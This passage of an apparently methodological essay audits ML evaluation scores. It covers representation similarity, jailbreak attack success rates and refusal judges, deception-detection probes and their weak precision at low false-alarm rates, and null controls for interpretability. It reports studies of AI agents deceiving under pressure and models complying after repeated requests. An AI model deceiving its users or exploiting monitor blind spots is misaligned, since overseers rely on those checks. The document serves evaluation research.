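| Rotate, reflect or renumber the units | 1 | 1 |
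| Shift every point by the same amount | 1 | 1 |
| Enlarge every direction equally | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch one direction threefold | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Both measures treat the cloud as a rigid shape that may also grow or shrink evenly. Whether the stretch in the last row is a real difference depends on the claim being tested. The stretch changes which direction dominates the activations, but a linear probe could read the same properties from both clouds after adjusting its weights. If the claim is that the same information is linearly readable from both clouds, a score of 0.78 is a false alarm.

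A measure that ignores rotation can give a false pass. Suppose one unit responds only to the digit 0 and another only to the digit 1. Rotating this pair by 45° gives two units that each respond to both digits. The rotation doesn't change the distances between inputs, so both measures give a perfect score, even though only the original network has specialised units.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra incentive to form groups of specialised units. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 with or without the incentive, and Procrustes similarity went from 0.950 to 0.941, a change that was not statistically significant. But a measure of how the units are organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

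That fall partly follows from the design, because the incentive acts directly on what the measure captures. The specialised networks' slightly lower accuracy on heavily blurred images, 28.2% compared with 31.8%, is more independent evidence. A high CKA doesn't show that two networks' units have the same functions, so an auditor should not rely on it to transfer a circuit or a safety finding from one network to another.

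### Do models converge on one representation?

The platonic representation hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network processes images and another text. Part of the evidence was that larger models scored higher on similarity measures such as CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two features of model size raise these scores even between unrelated networks.

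Width, the number of values in an activation, can raise similarity scores even between unrelated representations. For n inputs and two unrelated sets of random activations of width d, linear CKA averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192, roughly the range of widths in the study. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck.

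The correction is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If τ is the level that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they computed how strongly its score correlated with the capability of the language model:

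| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each cloud and counts how many appear in both. With 1,024 inputs, about 1% would match by chance, whatever the width. The measure also does not assume rigidity. When a sheet of paper is rolled up, points on it keep nearly all their close neighbours, although points at opposite ends of the sheet may now almost touch.

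The remaining evidence therefore favours a weaker hypothesis, that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar. They don't seem to agree on how far apart the inputs are, even at short range. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the original claim, which is fair, since full convergence would imply shared neighbours but not vice versa. A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, so their results weaken the case for convergence of the whole shape without ruling it out.

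### The choice of inputs can matter more than the measure

Choosing a better measure doesn't help if the comparison uses unrepresentative inputs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested this with vowels because their correct arrangement is known. Two resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a two-dimensional map, and standard signal processing measures these resonances from a recording without a neural network. The study scored 27 representations of speech in 15 languages by how well their distances between vowels matched the distances on this map.

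In English, pretrained audio models had an average advantage of 0.0545 over simple acoustic features. Two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times that advantage. The number of categories made almost no difference, as the average advantage changed by only about 0.005 between 5 and 28 categories.

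Merging categories also made weak representations look closer to strong ones. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12, while the six strongest gained only 0.03.

The choice of measure mattered less. CKA, Procrustes and a third measure, which correlates the two sets of distances, ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Part of that agreement came from controls that are easy to rank, such as untrained networks. Without them, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

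Rankings were also more stable than the sizes of the gaps. The rankings of the 27 representations from two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.93, but for two sets of five it was only 0.54. These numbers come from one language and one kind of sound, so they may not apply elsewhere. It is still worth listing the categories in any comparison, and repeating it with other reasonable sets before trusting a small difference.

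### Running the test

Before scoring any generated video, the auditor should score cases that are known to be good, covering every kind of motion in the domain:

1. List the kinds of motion. For video, these might include standing still, moving in a straight line, turning, bending at a joint, colliding, and changing shape like cloth or water.
2. Collect real clips of each kind, or render them from a simulator, and convert them to the resolution, frame rate and compression of the generated clips.
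3. Run the full pipeline on them and report each kind separately, along with the number of clips the software failed to measure.
4. Damage some of the good clips in known ways. Shrink an object evenly, warp a third of it, and warp all of it. The score should rise with the amount of damage.
5. Compare generated clips only with good clips that show the same kind of motion.

A handful of clips isn't enough to show that false alarms are rare. Even if 20 real clips of turning vehicles all pass, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Collecting real footage takes little effort compared with running most tests of a neural network, so there is little reason to stop at three clips per kind.

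For comparisons of representations, a known-good case is a copy of the same network after a change that shouldn't matter for the claim. If the claim is about linearly readable information, the auditor can stretch some directions of the copy and check that the score stays high. If the claim is about circuits, the auditor can rotate the copy, which changes what each unit computes, and check that the score falls. CKA and Procrustes fail both checks. The score between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights is a realistic upper limit for comparisons between different models.

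The results may show that a score works for only some kinds of motion. If good clips of one kind score consistently but higher than the rest, the auditor can give that kind its own baseline. If they score as badly as generated clips, as real turning vehicles did on PDI-Bench's rigidity term, a separate baseline won't help, and the auditor should exclude that kind of motion from the score's domain.

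## Checking what refusal rates, attack success rates and detector scores assume

To compute a refusal rate or an attack success rate (ASR), someone sends harmful requests to a model, counts the replies that qualify as refusals or successful attacks, and divides by the number of requests. The rule for deciding which replies qualify can misclassify some of them. Comparing two ASRs also assumes that they estimate the same quantity, and giving a model one overall refusal score assumes that its refusals reflect a single trait. Scores for detectors, such as probes for deception, usually average over alarm thresholds that nobody would use.

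### Counting refusals by their wording

The simplest rule is phrase matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot". In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, the rule counts every other reply as a success. It assumes that refusals use the listed phrases and that any other reply gives harmful help. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that 23.1% used phrase matching.

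The first assumption can fail because of a single character. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a search for phrases including "I can't" that missed several replies because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. A jailbreak test would count each refusal missed this way as a successful attack.

The second assumption fails when a reply neither refuses nor helps. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one type of attack on 150 combinations of request and model. Phrase matching counted 144 successes (96.0%), but a language model that checked whether the replies were specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only restated the request.

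A model may also comply with a request but fail to help. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sent 631 forbidden technical requests to 32 models and screened the answers for plausibility and danger with specialised software. Phrase matching would give the same score to the ten models that never refused, but the share of their responses that passed every check ranged from 0% to 24.4%.

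Both errors raise the ASR. Ran and colleagues tested 11 phrase-matching rules on Safe-RLHF, a set of human-labeled replies. Most rules caught at least 95% of the harmful replies, but only about 59% of the replies they counted as successes were harmful. The results imply that about 58% of all replies were harmful, so counting every reply as a success would have been almost as precise. The rules were more informative on another dataset, where precision was also just over half but only about 31% of replies were harmful.

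Phrase matching works much better for judging only whether a chat model refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with human labels on replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of the replies, and a trained classifier agreed with it on 96.3%.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using phrase matching to count unnecessary refusals, because a classifier trained to recognise harmful text doesn't directly measure refusal. In fine-tuned Gemma models, such a classifier usually found fewer unnecessary refusals than phrase matching did. In the base model, which had no chat training, the classifier found more (3.2% versus 0.4%). Base models don't reliably use stock refusal phrases, so auditors shouldn't use phrase matching to compare a model before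 and after chat training.

### How well model judges agree with people

Researchers now often have a language model or a trained classifier judge the replies. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six such evaluators with human labels:

- HarmBench uses a classifier trained to recognise specific harmful behaviours.
- JailbreakBench asks a language model for one overall verdict.
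- JailbreakRadar asks whether a reply meets three criteria.
- StrongReject checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant passages and judges only those.

Mu ran the last five on the same language model, so differences between them come from the procedure. One dataset had 400 replies from four models, including refusals. Three people labelled each reply as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted partial success as success. The other dataset had 330 replies from one model, with refusals already removed, and only 73 were successful attacks.

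JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject came next with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench was close behind. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar agreed noticeably less often.

Agreement alone can overstate how good an evaluator is. On the second set, calling every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time, so JailbreakBench's 85.5% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The counts below follow from the percentages Mu reports for that set.

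| | JADES | JailbreakBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks counted as successes | 67 | 55 |
| Successful attacks missed | 6 | 18 |
| Failed attacks counted as successes | 10 | 30 |
| Resulting ASR (human labels: 22.1%) | 23.3% | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's attack success rate is less than four percentage points too high, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were failures. Successes that it counted as failures partly offset this error, but they may not do so for another model or attack. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss that the errors partly cancel.

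JADES's creators also built the first dataset, so it may reflect their definition of success. JADES's lead on the second dataset is better evidence because JailMeter's creators built that one. Both datasets are in English and moderate in size.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It compares four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, with 6,642 human labels and finds that on average they did only slightly better than chance. But people labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already counted as harmful, and they agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of them. This selection removes the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the result doesn't mean judges are near chance on all replies.

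Some attacks produce many replies and keep the one a judge rates most harmful, which selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. A judge's accuracy on single replies can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the one it rates most harmful out of 100.

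### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals matter and what the attacker can do. They give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful:

- Conceptual coherence: the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing.
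- Measurement validity: each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability.

A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks, with ASRs of 89% and 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 responses per request for the attack with the higher ASR and used a scoring model to pick the one to judge, but had generated only one response per request for the other attack.

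The number of tries matters a great deal. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 1%, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% when K = 50 and 98% when K = 392. The reported rate at K = 50 is almost 40 times p, even though the model is no less safe.

Nobody can convert a one-try ASR into a 50-try ASR from the average alone, because requests differ. All three cases below have a one-try ASR of 1%:

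| Chance of success per try | ASR if any of 50 tries counts |
| --- | --- |
| 1% for every request | 39.5% |
| 2% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 31.8% |
| 100% for one request in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2 models. At most settings for output randomness, the one-try ASR stayed near 20%. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. On another set of requests, repeating each request 50 times without any attack gave an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had reached 88%, although with a different judge. An ASR that counts any success in 50 tries therefore needs a baseline of 50 tries with the unmodified request.

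### How judge errors distort a comparison

Measurement validity can fail when the test requests aren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one study. They found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, while seven cases were borderline and two were allowed. A high attack success rate on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

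It can also fail because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The expected ASR is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 60% and 46%. Solving for the error rates shows how this happens:

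| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge is readier to call its replies harmful. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent this, so an auditor needs both error rates for each system and each attack. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected estimate:

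α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives 0.5 for both systems. It becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any error in estimating them.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the scoring method. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each. Averaged over all the attacks, the ASR was 68.3% with phrase matching, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with a language-model judge. Neither the classifier nor the language model was consistently stricter. The classifier scored one attack at 0% and another at 62.7%, while the language model scored them at 37.3% and 2.7% respectively.

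Rankings of attacks changed too. On one model, attack A scored 32% with one reply per request, while attack B scored 64% with up to 25 replies. When the researchers limited both to five replies, A scored 66% and B scored 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches B could run, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

In another test, they sent Llama 2 each unmodified request 100 times. The three evaluators had counted no successes with one try per request. With 100 tries, phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and the language-model judge 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Nobody had validated the language-model judge for this use, and with only 50 requests, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 37% and 63%. Even so, a model that refuses a request once may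 comply when someone repeats it, and a refusal rate based on one try can't show this.

### One refusal score for several traits

Averaging refusals over many requests assumes that all the requests measure the same thing. Suppose a benchmark has 298 dangerous requests and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A model that refuses every dangerous request but reproduces all the copyrighted text scores 298/398, or 75%. A model that refuses every request for copyrighted text but answers 100 of the dangerous requests gets the same score.

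These are the proportions in HarmBench's set of requests, as used by HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five benchmarks. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single tendency to decline harmful requests could explain the leaderboard's results for 81 models. Four of the benchmarks might measure such a tendency. On three of them, models passed 92–94% of the items on average, which leaves too little variation to analyse. Models passed only 67% on HarmBench, so the researchers analysed its 398 usable items. A model passed an item only if both of the leaderboard's language-model judges gave it a perfect score.

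The first test used item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the chance that model i passes item j is

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates models, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the items measure only one trait, one θ per model should predict the results about as well as several.

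Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the results and predicted them from the rest. They measured error by log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true result. The best one-trait version had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests. The typical probability assigned to the true result rose from 72% to 77%. The three-trait version had the lower log-loss on all five random splits of the data.

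Copyright seems to account for much of the difference. Scores for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with copyright scores. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. So there is strong evidence against averaging copyright scores with the others, but weaker evidence for separating direct from embedded requests.

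The second test checked whether models with the same estimated tendency to refuse still differed by developer. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on a single score, 13 items separated OpenAI's models from Anthropic's. When they matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one item did. Some of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from mixing different kinds of request.

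This result is less secure than the first. It is based on 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one developer are not independent. Matching on a narrower set of items can also hide a real difference between developers. Both tests depend on the judges' verdicts, and neither shows how many traits there are.

Few benchmarks start from a definition that determines what the score should include. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 of them (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Most (79%) rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and 36 distinguish between levels of harm. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

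### High AUROC, few useful alarms

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%.

AUROC averages a detector's catch rate over all false-alarm rates, but a monitor that interrupts a person is only usable when the false-alarm rate is low. A detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything above would have an AUROC of 0.99, yet it would be useless to anyone who could tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%.

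In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressure. A language model then compared the agents' reports with what they had done. To test detection, the researchers fed transcripts of Gemini agents to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected 18.9% of the runs that contained such claims.

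Whether that is good enough depends on how rare deception is. If a share π of cases is deceptive, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The table applies this to 100,000 cases of which one in 1,000 is deceptive, using the detection rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| False-alarm rate | Deceptive cases detected | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
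| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

About 98% of the alarms would be wrong at the 1% threshold, and a lower threshold hardly helps. The detector could still be useful as a first filter, because a case that triggers an alarm is about 19 times more likely to be deceptive than a random one. But someone would have to review about 1,000 flagged cases to find 19 of the 100 deceptive ones.

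The table is probably too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn but counted detections per run, and the runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each honest turn had an independent 1% chance of an alarm, about 15% of honest runs would trigger one, and only about one alarm in 800 would be correct. False alarms probably cluster in particular runs, so the true figure may be less extreme. The detection rate is also uncertain, since 7 detections in 37 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 34%.

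A detector's precision depends on how common attacks are and which harmless runs the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. Its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks, and would be 0.4% if 0.1% were. Several detectors also raised more false alarms on harmless runs chosen to be difficult, which lowered their precision.

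*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) required monitors to catch at least 80% of harmful cases at false alarm rates of both 5% and 10%. On one dataset, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% at the 5% rate and 74% at the 10% rate. On another, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.935 caught 72% and 78%. Both did better than baselines that didn't use activations, so the probes added information even though they missed the target.

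AUROC is useful in research because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to measure how well a network's activations separate honest from deceptive replies. The paper acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need strict limits on false alarms.

### Different kinds of deception

A single score for a "deception detector" also assumes that a probe can detect deception from much the same signal wherever it occurs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with a common type of linear probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. They then tested it on ten datasets of replies the model had written itself.

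The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984, on a game whose instructions told the model to lie, to 0.374, on questions where the model knew the truth but had a reason to hide it. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one example, the model played a company spokesperson and truthfully admitted a fault, and the probe flagged the admission. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may have reacted to the model departing from its role.

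They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, some aimed at specific types of deception such as concealment or evasion. The average AUROC over the ten datasets was:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is too high as a forecast because the researchers chose each probe using the same dataset they scored it on. A fairer test used new examples of 16 known types of deception. The probe designed for each type beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three on only 8, so knowing the type in advance helps, but not reliably.

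On nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. So the activations usually contain information that separates honest from deceptive replies, but a probe trained on one kind of deception may not find it in another. Some of that near-perfect performance could also come from clues specific to each dataset.

An average can hide this problem when most of the test cases involve one type of deception. Zhang and colleagues also combined their probe for false claims with probes for concealment and evasive wording. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943, but 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in the test contained false claims, so a detector that missed every other kind of deception could score almost as well.

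### Using simple scores safely

Simple scores have real advantages. Phrase matching costs almost nothing, and anyone with the same replies and the same list gets the same result years later. A judge based on a commercial language model may change when the provider updates it. Ran and colleagues suggest using phrase matching as a first filter, which makes sense because most of the lists they tested missed few harmful replies. Each simple score needs its own check:

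| Score | Reason to use it | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase matching | Cheap and exactly repeatable | Have people read samples of both the refusals and the non-refusals it reports, for each model |
| Model judge | Can assess whether a reply helps | Measure both error rates for each model and attack, using the same selection of replies as in the final score |
| ASR | Easy to understand | Fix the number of tries, plot the rate against that number, and include unmodified requests |
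| Overall refusal score | One number per model | Report each kind of request separately, and test whether one trait predicts the results |
| AUROC | Needs no choice of threshold | Report detection at the false-alarm rate that the monitor's users can tolerate, for each type of deception |

People should label the replies without seeing the automatic verdict, using a written definition of success. The definition matters because a judge can disagree with human labels just by measuring something else. For example, the human labels used in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measure whether the model complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work, whereas StrongReject also rates how specific and convincing the reply is.

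Checking a detector often requires far more data than the original test. If one case in 1,000 is deceptive and the detector catches 18.9% of deceptive cases, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.019% for at least half of its alarms to be correct. To show that with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 16,000 honest cases with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had 295 runs without false claims. Even if none of those had triggered an alarm, the false-alarm rate per run could still have been as high as 1%.

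## Running the score where the right answer is known

An auditor can only test the assumptions that are in the ledger. To catch the ones nobody wrote down, the auditor runs the whole scoring procedure on a case with a known answer and checks whether the score is correct. For rigidity, this test used real videos, which revealed a problem with turning vehicles that was not apparent from the formula alone.

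Testing a score for explanations of networks requires other cases where the right answer is known. In a null control, the network lacks the property being explained, so the score should be bad. In a planted-answer control, researchers build a mechanism into the network, so the explanation that correctly describes it should score best. A third control varies the inputs while keeping the task the same. If one mechanism handles the whole task, an explanation found on some inputs should also work on the others.

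### Networks that have learned nothing

An SAE has too many features for people to describe, so researchers use a language model to write the descriptions and test them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether the resulting scores distinguish a trained network from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 features from each SAE. The language model described each feature using text that activated it. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score was the AUROC of these judgments.

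They ran the same procedure on four altered versions of each model:

- All weights random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the original embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- The model as it was before training.
- The trained model, with fresh noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token appears.

In the largest model, the scores for the first three versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the noise version scored near chance. The random versions did noticeably worse only in small models.

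The noise version suggests why random networks score so well. A random network turns the same word into the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "Wednesday" and almost nowhere else. "Active on the word Wednesday" accurately describes that feature. The score correctly measures whether a description predicts a feature's activity. A high score is a false pass only when someone takes it as evidence that training produced the feature.

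Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, and stayed low in the random models, so this measure distinguished the two. But the noise version had a high spread throughout, so a high spread doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is abstract. An auditor who used only one null control would have missed this.

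### Scores that do separate trained from random

Some other scores do better. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides eight scores for SAEs and applies several of them to a middle layer of Pythia-1B before and after training.

| Score | What it measures | Trained compared with untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing the activations directly | Accuracy on labelled concepts, such as a person's profession | 94% against 84% |
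| Sparse probing | The same, using only a few SAE features | Clearly higher |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Clearly higher |
| Automated descriptions | Whether a description predicts the feature's activity | Slightly higher |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features leaves other concepts intact | Lower |

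The scores that pass rely on labels for something the text is about, and training makes that information easier to read from the network. A description can instead be based on any regularity, even a single word.

Even so, the untrained network scores 84%. If guessing would score 50%, that accounts for 34 of the trained network's 44 points above chance. The words of the biography already contain much of what a probe needs to recognise a profession, and random layers don't destroy it. The result to report is therefore the 10-point gap between the two networks rather than the trained network's 94%.

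Targeted probe perturbation fails this control, but Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding much from the failure. The score measures how much a deletion lowers probe accuracy, and probes on the untrained network have less accuracy to lose. This is a fair objection to comparing the two networks, and it means an auditor needs a different null control for this score.

### SAEs with random parts

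Another null control keeps the trained network and randomises the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one of these parts frozen at random values. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move during training but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

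The table gives their results with about 160 active features. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE. Causal editing uses a BatchTopK SAE and tests whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

| SAE | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.73 |
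| Decoder frozen | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, and that current scores can't show that features are meaningful. The second row supports this, but features held to a similarity of 0.8 with their random start could still have learned a lot. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a feature can stay within that limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that training favours. When the random part was fully frozen, both scores fell well below those of the trained SAE, so both scores pass this test.

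Description scores and sparse probing depend on when features are active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the relevant null control is an SAE with a frozen encoder. In that control, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, while descriptions for the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Description scores therefore pass this test too, although they barely passed the test with a random network.

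Sparse probing does worst. In a BatchTopK SAE with 225 active features, the single best feature for a concept identified it with accuracy 0.70 after full training and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. Guessing scores 0.50, so the frozen encoder's random activity patterns achieved three quarters of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. Choosing the best of 73,728 features favors these chance matches.

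### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 places has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have the same weakness, and that researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. An estimate needs a stated target, a measure of uncertainty and an explicit alternative that the data could have supported. One useful alternative is that a random network would have scored just as well. Chance performance is a poor alternative, because nobody seriously proposes that activations contain no information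 about the input.

To test that alternative, the auditor runs the full procedure on B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks reaches the real score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. This test takes little computation for probes, because nobody has to retrain the network. For SAEs, however, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours each, so 20 null runs would take about 240 GPU-hours.

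The paper applies the test to probes on BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than those on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. BERT may still represent sentiment. Probes on the randomized copies can detect it too because a word like "awful" is a strong clue and remains readable after passing through random layers.

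A third experiment shows how the choice of random network changes what the comparison measures. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured only what the later layers add. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the model. The model does learn where places are, but most of the information the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

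Testing every layer brings back the salmon study's problem of multiple comparisons. With 12 layers, the usual correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which is only possible with at least 239 random networks. An easier method is to compare the best layer's score in the trained network with the best layer's score in each random one. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough.

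### When several explanations score perfectly

A score that beats a random network is responding to something real, but the highest-scoring explanation may still be wrong. To check whether that explanation is right, the auditor needs a network whose mechanism is known.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why with another network, in which components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a candidate circuit, someone sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, each of which omits half of the real mechanism.

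A different intervention will separate the tied circuits, but more data of the same kind won't. When the input is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1. The circuit {B} ignores A and predicts 0, so it fails. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves {A, B}. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates, so a perfect score may only narrow the choice to a set of circuits.

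### Planted features

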